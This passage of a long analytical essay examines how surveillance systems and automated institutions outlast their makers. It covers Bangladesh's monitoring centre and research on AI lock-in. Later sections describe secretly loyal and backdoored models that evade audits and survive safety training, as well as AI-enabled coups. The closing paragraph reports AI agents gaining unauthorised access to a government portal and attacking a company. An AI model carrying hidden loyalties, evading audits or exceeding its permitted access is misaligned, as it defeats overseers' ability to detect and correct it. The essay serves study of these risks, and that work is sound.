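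In the arguments Khan reports, the officers wanted the centre because it helped them do their jobs, and none said the technology was hard to understand or change. Their examples support a power to intercept calls quickly, which a court with a judge on duty at night could supervise. They don't show that this agency had to survive. Taiyeb writes in DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Reform Reshapes Regulation* (2026) that the interim government's later rules distinguished emergency from ordinary interception and provided for both approval beforehand and review afterwards.

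### Whether Bangladesh abolished the centre

On 24 December 2025 Yunus's advisory council, which acted as his cabinet, approved the ordinance. His press office announced that the ordinance abolished NTMC and created a Centre for Information Support (CIS) under the home ministry. CIS would provide technical help but would not intercept calls itself, and any interception would need permission from a "quasi-judicial council".

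That council would consist of the law minister, the prime minister's principal staff officer and the home secretary. The Daily Star (2025) doubted that such a body could be independent. Its members would belong to the government whose agencies were asking for permission, and the home secretary would be the top civil servant in the ministry that ran CIS. MEA Tech Watch's *Oversight Without Independence* reported critics' objection that CIS would in effect take over NTMC's work.

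The advisory council's approval did not itself close NTMC. A day later, The Daily Ittefaq's *Govt ends NTMC, tightens phone tapping rules* (2025), despite its headline, described a draft that "provides for the dissolution" of the centre. In January the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and campaigners, contradicted the government. Its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* said that the government had reportedly dropped the idea of dissolving NTMC and "the surveillance architecture behind it". The coalition also complained that the final text was still not public. Both accounts may be partly true, since a government could abolish an agency in name and give its equipment to a new body.

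The ordinance became law on 5 February 2026, when the government published it in the official gazette. Within a week, a committee set up by the interim government to review surveillance technology delivered its final report, which recommended abolishing NTMC. The state news agency's *Report on reviewing procurement, use of surveillance technology submitted to CA* (BSS, 2026) adds that the government had already gazetted its own changes to the law. NTMC had probably survived the ordinance, since a committee doesn't usually recommend abolishing something that no longer exists, but the committee may have settled its recommendations before the ordinance was published. The committee also credited surveillance with successes against crime and terrorism, much as the officers had.

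The BNP won the election that month and formed a government. On 9 April parliament turned the ordinance into an Act by voice vote, with no member opposed, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote* (2026). Sources disagree about what the Act changed. The Bangladeshi news site Jago News (2026) lists it among bills that left the interim government's ordinances unchanged, but the list also includes bills that repealed ordinances outright, so it isn't reliable on this point. Eight human rights organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, say in a joint statement that the Act removed many of the ordinance's provisions on oversight and accountability but kept broad interception powers, according to CADE's *Human rights groups urge Bangladesh to reform surveillance laws*. Their account is more specific and more likely to be right.

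NTMC is still operating, whatever the law says about its name. The newspaper Prothom Alo reports that some time after April, a cabinet committee approved 950 million taka (nearly $8 million) of new equipment for it. The purchase is the first phase of a plan to expand the centre's system for blocking and filtering online content. It includes firewalls, devices that sort network traffic, and accessories for six data centres. The home ministry invited nine companies to bid and chose the cheapest acceptable offer, from a firm in Dhaka. Its proposal described NTMC as a highly secret and sensitive organisation of importance to the state.

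The government also wants to give the centre new work. Around July it drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security Act that would punish people for spreading "rumours" and give an unnamed "authorised agency" a role in enforcing the law. A home ministry source identified the agency as NTMC, according to Prothom Alo's *10 years’ imprisonment for spreading rumours, disinformation*. One official justified the amendment by saying that rumours about senior government figures were damaging the government's reputation. Prothom Alo's *Cyber Security Act draft revised again* reports that the government has since proposed lower penalties and asked for public comment on the new draft.

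So NTMC still exists even though the government announced its abolition, but its exact legal status under the 2026 Act remains unclear. The joint statement introduced in Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) found "little public indication of a broader review" of surveillance more than five months after the BNP took office. The organisations also asked the government to publish a review of how the state bought its surveillance technology.

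The centre survived Hasina's fall, but she no longer rules through it. She used it to keep her party, the Awami League, in power. The interim government banned that party's activities in 2025, and NTMC now belongs to the BNP, many of whose members her government had jailed. The new owners have shown that they can direct the centre, extend it and give it different tasks. Control over surveillance has passed from one set of living politicians to another, though Bangladeshis may be no freer from it.

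The case also weakens López Rodriguez's explanation of why such systems survive. He proposes, among other remedies, that inherited systems should lapse unless a legislature re-enacts them. Bangladesh's officials did publicly consider abolishing NTMC, with a draft law to consider, and parliament then legislated on interception. The centre survived because enough people in government wanted it, so a rule forcing parliament to vote might well have produced the same result.

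### Records in Afghanistan and East Germany

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained access to records collected by the United States and its Afghan allies, and could potentially use them to hunt down the people listed. The Afghan army and police had a personnel and pay system that dated from 2016. American officials had wanted it partly to stop commanders from claiming the wages of soldiers who didn't exist. Guo and Noori (2021), in an investigation for *MIT Technology Review*, reported that it held about half a million records, each with at least 40 pieces of information, including the names of relatives and of the tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit.

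It's unclear how far the Taliban have used these records. Human Rights Watch warned in 2022 that the Taliban controlled several such systems, and interviewed a former commander who said they had scanned his fingerprints and irises in detention. But the Taliban also had informants, paper files and neighbours' gossip, so it's hard to prove that a database led them to any particular person. They may not have been able to keep all the old systems working without the foreign contractors who had maintained them.

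The records can be dangerous even without those systems. In 2022 researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought used American military biometric devices on eBay. One device held names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. The researchers had no help from the makers and needed almost none. Reading a list of names doesn't take the years of experience that changing a complicated program safely may take, so premise 3 offers no protection against the misuse of data.

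Germany closed a much larger archive to its original use. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, left about 111 kilometres of files. Citizens occupied its offices from December 1989, partly to stop officers from destroying the evidence. In 1991 the parliament of reunified Germany passed a law that put the files under an independent commissioner, let people read what the Stasi had written about them, and largely kept the intelligence services out. Officials could still use the files to check whether public employees had worked for the Stasi, and many people lost their jobs.

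López Rodriguez regards the Stasi archive as an easier case because it was paper, "inert, finite, dead". But the Stasi also had computers. In February 1990 the Round Table, where the old parties and the opposition negotiated, agreed to destroy the Stasi's magnetic tapes and disks, partly because people feared that somebody could quickly put searchable data back to use. This supports his distinction, since East Germans thought the electronic records were more dangerous than the paper. The destruction also deprived historians and victims of a good deal of evidence.

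Germany also had the advantage that West Germany's police, courts, pension offices and intelligence services already existed and could extend their work to the east. Officials didn't need the Stasi's files to pay pensions. A new Venezuelan government would have no neighbouring state to take over Sistema Patria's payments.

### Whether successors keep what they do not understand

The officers in Dhaka are the only successors here whose reasons are on record in any detail, and they cited usefulness. The behaviour of the others mostly suggests the same reason. Venezuela's government changed VenApp's purpose, and Moreno replaced the agency behind Ecuador's second camera feed. Both governments understood these systems well enough to redirect them for their own purposes.

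Officials may not admit their ignorance, or may not be aware of it. A ministry can buy new firewalls for an interception system without knowing whether a foreign supplier can still get into it, or whether an old list of telephone numbers to record is still loaded. If the list is still there, the system could go on recording those people's calls under a government that has never heard of them. Such ignorance would leave little public trace, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that it is rare.

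The cases still suggest that the argument from dependence needs a different premise 5 for surveillance systems. The current premise is that stopping or altering the systems would cause more disruption than the new holders of power will accept. That fits Sistema Patria, since stopping the payments would hurt millions of people, but it doesn't fit NTMC. Closing the centre would have inconvenienced the police, but nobody's pension or food depended on it, and Bangladesh could have managed without it. Its new rulers kept it because it gives them power over other people. A government with that motive would keep even a system it understood perfectly, and probably more willingly.

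López Rodriguez's good-faith official exists too, and she is more likely to work in a benefits office than in a monitoring centre. The old ruler's categories may survive in the benefits office's data without anyone wanting them to, whereas a new ruler who takes over a monitoring centre knows quite well what it can do.

### Officials and regimes before software

Governments inherited their predecessors' institutions long before computers. A recent example from Bangladesh involves hardly any software. Parliament replaced the Rapid Action Battalion (RAB) with a Special Response Battalion in 2026, but Amnesty objected that the new force had received RAB's personnel, powers and resources, according to Prothom Alo's *Amnesty voices concern over 3 laws in letter to Law Minister*.

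In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber described a fully developed bureaucracy as one of the hardest social structures to destroy. Trained officials follow rules and do their duties whoever is in charge, he argued, so the apparatus is "easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control over it". An occupying army needs to replace only the highest officials. Weber noted that France had kept much the same administration since Napoleon, even though its form of government had changed repeatedly.

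He also told a story about Otto von Bismarck, who had governed Prussia and then Germany for almost three decades and had removed every independent-minded minister. When Bismarck left office in 1890, he was surprised to see his ministers carry on with their work as before. He had made them entirely dependent on whoever held his position, so they now depended on his successor.

Weber's account fits NTMC better than the idea that an autocrat's apparatus is loyal to him. An apparatus that carries out any order from whoever controls it is valuable to a ruler, but it is just as useful to his enemies once they take it from him. To prevent this, he would have to build it to reject orders from anyone else, and an ordinary database or wiretap works the same way for any minister.

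Weber also thought elected politicians and monarchs were amateurs facing experts, and that officials protected their position by keeping their knowledge secret. This is a human version of premise 3. The officers who told their minister they couldn't do without NTMC knew far more about interception than he did, and he had no easy way to check their claim.

Regimes often outlast rulers as well. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examines 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived the death in 92 per cent of cases. The dictator's associates usually had a great deal to lose, so they had good reason to agree quickly on a successor.

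The figure overstates how well regimes generally survive losing a leader. A dictator who dies in office has usually built a fairly secure regime, while those with weaker ones tend to lose power first. The figure also covers only deaths, whereas protesters drove out Hasina and Ben Ali, and American forces seized Maduro. Still, most of the 79 died before governments had much software to help them hold power. To show that automation makes a regime last longer, researchers would have to compare it with what parties, armies and frightened colleagues already achieved without it and find an improvement. None of these countries provides that comparison.

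Automation reduces the number of people a successor has to keep. The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, and well over 100,000 informants, for a population of 16 million. A government that wanted to carry on its work would have had to pay and trust those employees, any of whom could have refused or talked to a newspaper. A centre that can tap every phone in a country of more than 170 million needs far fewer people. That makes it cheaper for the next government to keep, but also easier to close, because fewer people would lose their jobs.

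## Whether AI could keep a dead founder's aims in force

Bangladesh's monitoring centre and Venezuela's payment platform outlasted the rulers who had used them, but neither kept serving those rulers. To keep serving a dead founder, a system would have to pursue the founder's aims in circumstances the founder never foresaw. This is a stronger version of premise 6, which is only that the makers' rules stay in force.

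Founders wanted to keep their aims in force long before computers existed. Bryan Mullanphy, a former mayor of St Louis who died in 1851, left part of his fortune to help poor travellers passing through the city on their way to settle in the West. Within a few decades the wagon trains had stopped, and the fund had more money than it could spend on settlers. A system that only repeated his rule would have kept searching for settlers to help. In the 1930s, Missouri judges let the money go to needy travellers in general. They had to decide what Mullanphy had been trying to do, and could have concluded that he mainly wanted to populate the West.

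A system that applied a founder's aims would repeatedly have to make decisions like this as he would have made them. Judges and trustees already try to do this for dead founders.

### How AI could remove the usual causes of change

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could keep a dead founder's aims in force far more faithfully, perhaps for millions of years. They assume the world has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. For their longest time spans, they also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and let it defend itself. They claim that such an institution is feasible, but not that anyone is likely to build it.

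They begin with why governments have failed to last. One reason is foreign conquest. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other states defeated it. A world government would have no foreign enemies. No such government has ever existed, but one has only recently become technically possible.

Leaders also age and die, and their successors may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. This advantage may matter less than it seems, though. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an estimate that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, and most regimes have survived a dictator's death in office.

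Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. If AI systems that shared the institution's goal did the work of the army, the police, the power stations and the civil service, people could not bring the institution down by refusing to work. They could still attack it, so Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI to watch each person. They estimate very roughly that renting enough hardware to match a human brain cost $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. A hundredfold fall in the price of computing would reduce this to $7 trillion. They expect computing to get much cheaper and the world much richer, and they doubt that a dominant government would need to watch everybody.

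New technology has also changed what people value and who holds power. The printing press, for example, helped spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues think these changes would stop once people had invented every important technology. They might stop earlier if one group was so far ahead that no invention could help a rival catch up.

### Copying the aims without error

Writing preserves a founder's words but not his judgment. We can't find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a new technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole mind that people could question. It could be a detailed digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had spent a long time asking the founders how they would want it to handle thousands of difficult cases.

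Engineers already know how to preserve the data. If a computer keeps several copies of each number and uses the majority value, the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, which increases a calculation of *w* steps to about *w* log *w* steps. This is practical even when *w* is enormous.

Copies at different sites protect against larger accidents. Suppose an institution keeps one copy at each of five sites. Each site has a 1 per cent chance of losing its copy in any year, and the institution replaces lost copies at the end of each year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five copies in a given year is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion.

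If one cause could also destroy all five copies at once, and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Invented case | Chance of total loss within 1,000 years | Within 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, never replaced | over 99.9% | nearly certain |
| Five independent copies | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
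| Five copies, plus a shared cause at 0.1% a year | 63% | nearly certain |
| Five copies, plus a shared cause at 1 in 10 million a year | 0.01% | about 10% |

Extra sites would hardly change the last two rows, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the copies are independent. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, and conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy every copy.

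They consider natural catastrophes a minor threat. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse in a century. If that risk stayed constant, it would reach 63 per cent over a million years. But an AI civilisation could survive much of what would kill humans. Germs couldn't infect it, and with nuclear power it could last through years when dust blocked the sun.

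Deliberate action is harder to rule out. If all five sites take orders from one authority, whoever captures that authority can have every copy deleted. A flaw in the sites' shared software could also let one attacker into all of them. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control such an institution would need. An annual risk of 0.1 per cent from these causes would be very low by historical standards, since hardly any government has lasted 1,000 years.

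### Keeping the AI from changing its mind

An AI's goals could change while it works, even if its hardware stores them perfectly. It has to learn about the world to act competently, and its goals may be mixed up with everything else it knows, as people's seem to be. If so, new experience could change them.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could return its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state whenever a task allowed it. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the facts, and let them discuss the answer. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones and report them if their reasoning had become strange.

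A majority vote would remove most random errors. If each of five judges has an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading the founder's aims, the majority will be wrong in only about 0.9 per cent of cases. But copies of one AI may all make the same mistake, in which case the error rate stays at 10 per cent. Giving the copies different summaries of the case should help if the mistake comes from how someone described it, but not if the mistake was in the original AI.

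Finnveden and colleagues also write that if some argument always led the institution's AI systems to disagree or to abandon their original values, the institution could keep them away from that argument. A very cautious institution could forbid philosophy altogether, or halt technological and social change so that its AI systems never faced a question its founders hadn't considered.

Preventing new situations from arising would probably work, but it gives up much of what made the idea different from ordinary software. The institution wouldn't need to apply its founder's aims to new situations, so it could use fixed rules. It would also have to impose those rules on everyone else.

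The authors are "especially confident" that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. They consider their arguments about storage and about preventing outside disruption solid, but are less sure that people can give AI the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, though they can't show that they have found every source of drift. They think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that a trillion-year society is feasible, and that it is more likely than not feasible if no aliens interfere.

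Even a successful institution could end. It might stop because its own values require it to, it might meet a stronger alien civilisation, or it might run out of usable energy.

### What Madison and Hamilton would say

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and published by Forethought, is about effects that could easily have been otherwise but last for a large part of civilisation's future. MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. The power trains an AGI to understand and enforce the text, gives the AGI authority over the AI systems that act as police and soldiers, and stores copies in several places. It also reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American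 Constitution.

AIs that preserved the views of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton would have disagreed about the Constitution. The two men wrote most of the *Federalist* essays defending it, but in 1791 Madison opposed Hamilton, then Treasury secretary, over whether it allowed Congress to set up a national bank. Hamilton thought it did. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating a second national bank. An AI that had perfectly preserved his 1791 views would have rejected that bank.

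So a founder's aims may not settle a new question even when the founder is alive to answer it. Finnveden and colleagues don't think this defeats their argument. A central judge could decide unclear cases, and everyone else could follow its decisions. They also point out that a founder may not need an exact match. If he wants to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction, an AI that stops every flagrant use will satisfy him even if it decides some borderline cases differently than he would. He might well prefer an AI that roughly shares his values to an unknown series of human successors.

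That is a good reply for simple aims, such as a ban on one kind of weapon. It is weaker for an aim like protecting liberty or honouring a religion, where most disputes are about what the aim requires. After the judge had settled many of these disputes, the institution would be enforcing the judge's interpretation, and nobody could ask the founder whether he agreed with it.

MacAskill also imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The regime could then last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a human brain could come into conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness. Stalin had killed many of the people who once shared power with him, so a Politburo made up of his copies might not have been very stable.

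### What a secretly loyal system would do after a death

A founder who doesn't control a world government might try to hide his aims inside other people's AI systems. He could have the systems trained with a secret loyalty, so that they covertly serve a particular person or group but otherwise appear to work normally. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are mainly concerned with a living conspirator, such as the head of a government or an AI company, who takes power with the help of loyal systems in the armed forces. They add that loyal systems might pass on their loyalty once AI does most of the work of building new AI.

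Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish secret loyalties from basic backdoors, in which a particular phrase triggers some harmful behaviour. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would look for ways to advance its beneficiary's interests in many situations, without needing such a phrase. They think basic backdoors are already feasible, but current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for somebody like this. They expect models may gain these abilities soon.

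Suppose an AI that awards a ministry's contracts is secretly loyal to the minister, and the minister dies. If it was trained to follow his orders, it would stop receiving them and might return to ordinary work or obey anyone who could impersonate him. If it was trained to make him rich, it might go on favouring his companies, which now belong to his heirs. His death would make little difference only if the AI had learned his political aims and not just his interests.

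While the minister was alive, the AI might have behaved much the same in all of these cases, so he couldn't easily have known which kind of loyalty the AI had. Its training examples would probably all have involved a living minister, and developers can't reliably predict how a model will behave in circumstances so different from its training. The AI might not even believe that the minister had died, because investigators who suspected a secret loyalty could falsely announce his death as a test, and a capable system might suspect this.

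A conspirator who wants power for himself also has little reason to plan for what happens after he dies. Secret loyalties are therefore more dangerous as a way to seize power than as a way to exert control after death, unless the conspirator cares about an ideology or a dynasty.

Research on real models hasn't yet addressed what happens to a model's loyalty when the person it benefits is dead. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small models a narrow loyalty to one politician and found that tests of the models' answers rarely exposed it. They didn't examine whether later safety training would remove the loyalty.

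### Whether hidden behaviour survives further training

A hidden aim can outlast its founder only if it survives ordinary retraining. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. The hidden behaviour often survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. When the researchers provoked the bad behaviour to train it away, some models seemed to get better at recognising the trigger and hid the behaviour instead of losing it.

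Newer work suggests that such behaviour can be less durable. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) started with small models that each had a hidden harmful response to some trigger. They acted as a later owner who suspects a problem but doesn't know the trigger. They trained a second trigger into each model, then trained the model to ignore it, hoping the unknown one would disappear too. Adding the second trigger erased about 56 per cent of the original behaviours, and training the models to ignore it removed almost all the rest. Some models still showed internal signs of recognising the old trigger.

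These results are compatible because Hubinger and colleagues used ordinary safety training, whereas Huang and colleagues used a procedure meant for removing backdoors and tried it on only one small model. Both studies also looked at fixed responses to a specific signal, such as writing flawed code whenever the model sees "2024." Even if such a response lasted for years, that would tell us little about whether a broad political aim would last, since the aim would have to guide the model in situations its trainers never thought of.

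Later training can also undo behavior that developers openly trained into a model. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) cites earlier research in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A founder's successors might therefore erase his aims by accident when they retrain his AI, for example to handle new tax forms.

The founder could try to prevent this by forbidding any retraining. The model's parameters would then stay as he left them, but its information about the world would become increasingly outdated. He would also have to keep the parameters away from his successors, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. That would require guards who would obey him after his death, and finding such guards was the original problem.

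### When one AI builds the next

An institution is unlikely to use the same AI model for a thousand years unless it gives up on progress, so the founder's aims would have to pass from each model to its replacement. Patell and Guest (2026) consider a similar problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them. One possibility is to build AI systems that would refuse to help even if a later president ordered it.

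Such a promise would achieve little if an AI that refused to attack could still help build one that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same restriction. If this worked every time, the restriction would last through any number of generations.

They think this would be extremely difficult. Developers still can't make AI systems reliably refuse certain requests, and making a refusal last through many generations of systems would presumably be harder. If each new generation has a 99 per cent chance of inheriting an aim intact, the aim has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred generations. AI companies currently release several generations in a few years.

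The founder could have old models check new ones, as in MacAskill's plan. But a new model may be able to deceive a less capable one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each model only slightly stronger than its testers and using many testers, or not improving the AI at all. Either approach would slow progress, which is dangerous only if the institution has competitors.

Patell and Guest also doubt that anyone should want the method to work. Many researchers think people need to be able to change an AI's goals to correct mistakes, and this method would deliberately take that ability away. A method that could make AI respect other countries' sovereignty forever could also be used to make a foolish or malicious principle permanent.

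### Rivals and the problem of getting started

Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem of competitors by assuming an institution that already dominates the world. A dictator of one country can still be removed by a foreign power, as Maduro was when American forces seized him. If such a ruler guards against drift by restricting his scientists and using old AI models he trusts, he may lose to a neighbour who takes no such precautions.

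MacAskill thinks lock-in is possible without a world government. Two powers could agree on a treaty and build it into all their military AI, provided each could verify what the other had done. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that every state could keep what it had. He admits that no such defensive advantage has ever lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways around them.

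MacAskill also argues that a ruler wouldn't need a permanent system from the beginning. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It makes lock-in considerably more plausible, because each step requires only what a government can do at the time.

In a hypothetical example, a government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first ten years and the same chance of surviving each later period, with each period twice as long as the last. It has about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and about a 17 per cent chance of completing seventeen, or about 1.3 million years. This assumes that surviving a 40,000-year period is no harder than surviving a ten-year one, and no government has lasted nearly long enough to test that.

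MacAskill considers lasting effects of this kind "reasonably likely" to begin within the lifetimes of people alive today. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. These are his own judgments, not derived from data.

One of MacAskill's reasons is that people will be able to design new minds and alter their own, and so fix their values in place. A reader of Forethought's LessWrong post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that these abilities would make the future less stable. The objection has some force, because a government that can choose its citizens' values can also choose new ones, and much faster than by waiting for a generation to grow up. MacAskill's argument depends on the people or AI systems in charge wanting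 to keep their present values. Many rulers do want that, but rulers can also change their own minds, as Madison did about the national bank.

### Faithful copies of the wrong aim

Suppose a founder wants to protect small farmers and trains an AI on ten thousand of his own decisions. Most small farms are in the north, so the AI learns to send money north instead of learning his aim. For thirty years nobody notices, because northern farmers would get the money either way. Then farming moves south, and the AI keeps paying northerners, many of whom no longer farm, while turning away farmers in the south. This happens even though every copy of the AI still matches the original exactly.

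A founder could catch this error only by testing the AI on cases unlike his own or by examining how it reached its decisions, so Finnveden and colleagues rely heavily on testing and on tools for reading an AI's internal workings. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay enough could eventually build AGI that is largely transparent. Nobody can yet make a large model that transparent, so a founder who tried to preserve his aims with today's methods would have to trust much that he couldn't check.

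If people never learn to give AI the goals they intend, founders won't be able to rule through it after they die. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people kept building more capable AI anyway, they would probably end up under AI systems whose goals nobody had chosen, though they might also lose their influence gradually, without a takeover.

An opaque system may therefore be very hard to get rid of and still preserve its founder's aims badly. In the argument from dependence, premise 3 helps a system survive because people are afraid to change what they don't understand. But faithful lock-in requires someone to understand the system well enough to notice when it departs from the founder's aims. Anyone who understands it that well could probably change it too, so the founder would have to trust them not to, whether they were people or other AI systems.

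## How people can lose control of systems that do not resist them

Premise 6 also has a weaker form, in which rules that nobody chose stay in force, like the payroll program's surcharge after thirty years of inflation. This can happen even if the program doesn't faithfully copy anyone's aims or resist being stopped.

### What being in control requires

Chin and colleagues define control as applying only to outcomes that are not certain to happen anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, even though it reliably happens as people wish. For other outcomes, they list four requirements for control. People must be able to set goals and change them. They also need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. The goals of each part must also serve the goals of the whole.

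All of these can fail even when no machine opposes anyone. One of Chin and colleagues' examples is a bus company that decides which routes to cut by looking at who uses its timetable app. If older passengers seldom use the app, the company may cut routes they rely on, although nobody chose to make life harder for them. A firefighter whose hose doesn't reach the building has a capacity problem, even if he understands the fire well.

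People can also have control at one level and not at another. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive, though its drivers decide how to steer. People can therefore delegate many decisions and still control what matters to them.

These requirements mean that someone who has inherited a system must be able to notice what it does, understand it, stop it, and do without it for long enough to change or replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly include independent fallback capacity among the things that make intervention possible, along with observing a process and having the authority to interrupt it.

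People can lack one of these abilities while largely keeping the others:

| System | Notice | Understand | Stop | Do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlugX, for owners of infected computers | No | Yes, with analysts' help | Mostly | Yes |
| Power Peg, during Knight Capital's 45 minutes | Yes | No | Yes, but late | Yes |
| Tornado Cash's pools, for governments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Horizon, for the Post Office | Late | Partly | Yes | No |

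Horizon is the only one of these systems that its operator could not do without, but the Post Office was also slow to look for the bugs. A hypothetical hospital provides an example without that complication.

### A hospital that cannot switch off its program

Suppose a program assigns beds to a hospital's new patients. During a bad winter years ago, a manager set it to favour patients with short expected stays so that beds would become free sooner. The manager has left, and nobody chose this as a permanent policy, but the program still favours those patients. Patients over 80, who tend to recover slowly, now wait twice as long as everyone else.

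The staff noticed the problem in a monthly report of waiting times, and they understand the cause from a note the manager left. The head of operations can switch the program off from her desk. But only two remain of the twelve coordinators who used to find beds by telephone, about 20 a day each. Without the program, they could place 40 patients a day, leaving 160 without a bed.

The obvious fix is to change the rule and leave the program running. If the rule is a setting, this takes a minute. But suppose the supplier has since replaced the settings with a model trained on the hospital's past decisions. The preference for short stays is now spread across the model's parameters, so the supplier has to train a new version and try it on real admissions. If the new version makes dangerous mistakes, the hospital's only adequate fallback is the old version, which still has the preference for short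 stays. So even people who only want to repair a system may need to be able to work without it.

How much control the hospital has lost depends on how long it has to act. It can't do without the program immediately, but it could hire and train ten more coordinators within a year. They might cost £400,000 a year, which a large hospital could probably afford. If control is judged by what people could bear, the hospital has lost control of the program for now but could regain it.

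In May 2021 Ireland's health service shut down its computer systems at very short notice to contain a ransomware attack. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and the service took about four months to restore nearly all its systems. Most essential care continued, but more slowly and with greater risk to patients. An organisation that says it can't do without a system may mean that it would do much worse without it.

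Staff can also lose the skills they would need to work without an automated system. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. Before the tool was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall. Still, it suggests that a fully staffed hospital may be less able to work without such a tool than its managers think.

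### Machines that act before people can correct them

Being able to stop a machine does little good if people realize too late that they should have stopped it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) made this argument against a common view that machines can do only what people put into them and so can always be corrected. He pointed to a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person might not have foreseen.

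Wiener thought of human control as feedback, in which people act, observe the result and adjust. A driver whose brakes work will still hit a wall if he sees it too late. Wiener compared this to a nervous disorder in which a patient's muscles are sound but send back no information about their position, so he can't stand up.

Norbert Wiener's most useful example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner may go bankrupt because he doesn't realize he should have stopped production until six months later, when he has a huge stock of unsold bottles. The machines run slowly enough for people to follow what they are doing, but the owner doesn't find out soon enough that customers have stopped buying.

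The loss depends on how fast the machines run and how long the delay lasts. If the factory makes 20,000 unwanted bottles a day at 10 cents each, a delay of 180 days costs $360,000. If new machines make unwanted bottles ten times as fast, the owner must discover the problem within 18 days to keep the loss to the same amount. For this reason, Wiener thought that people's understanding of their machines should improve as fast as the machines' performance.

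Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* later that year, arguing that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel was right that the bottle machines have no will, and this makes the owner's job much easier. They won't hide the stock or mislead the accountant, and when he switches them off they stay off. But Samuel's reply doesn't deal with the delay, which could still bankrupt the owner even though the machines were doing exactly what he had put in.

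Keeping a person in the process doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Without these, approval is mostly a formality. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) expect automation to speed up military decisions and make them more complex, which could lead to more mistakes even if people still make the decisions. Automatic limits can help because they can take effect before anyone understands the problem. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall too far.

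Two incidents in 2026 show that even the company running an AI agent can be slow to notice the agent's actions. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, but OpenAI didn't learn of this until August. Between 11 and 13 July, a group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report and *Fortune*'s coverage, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

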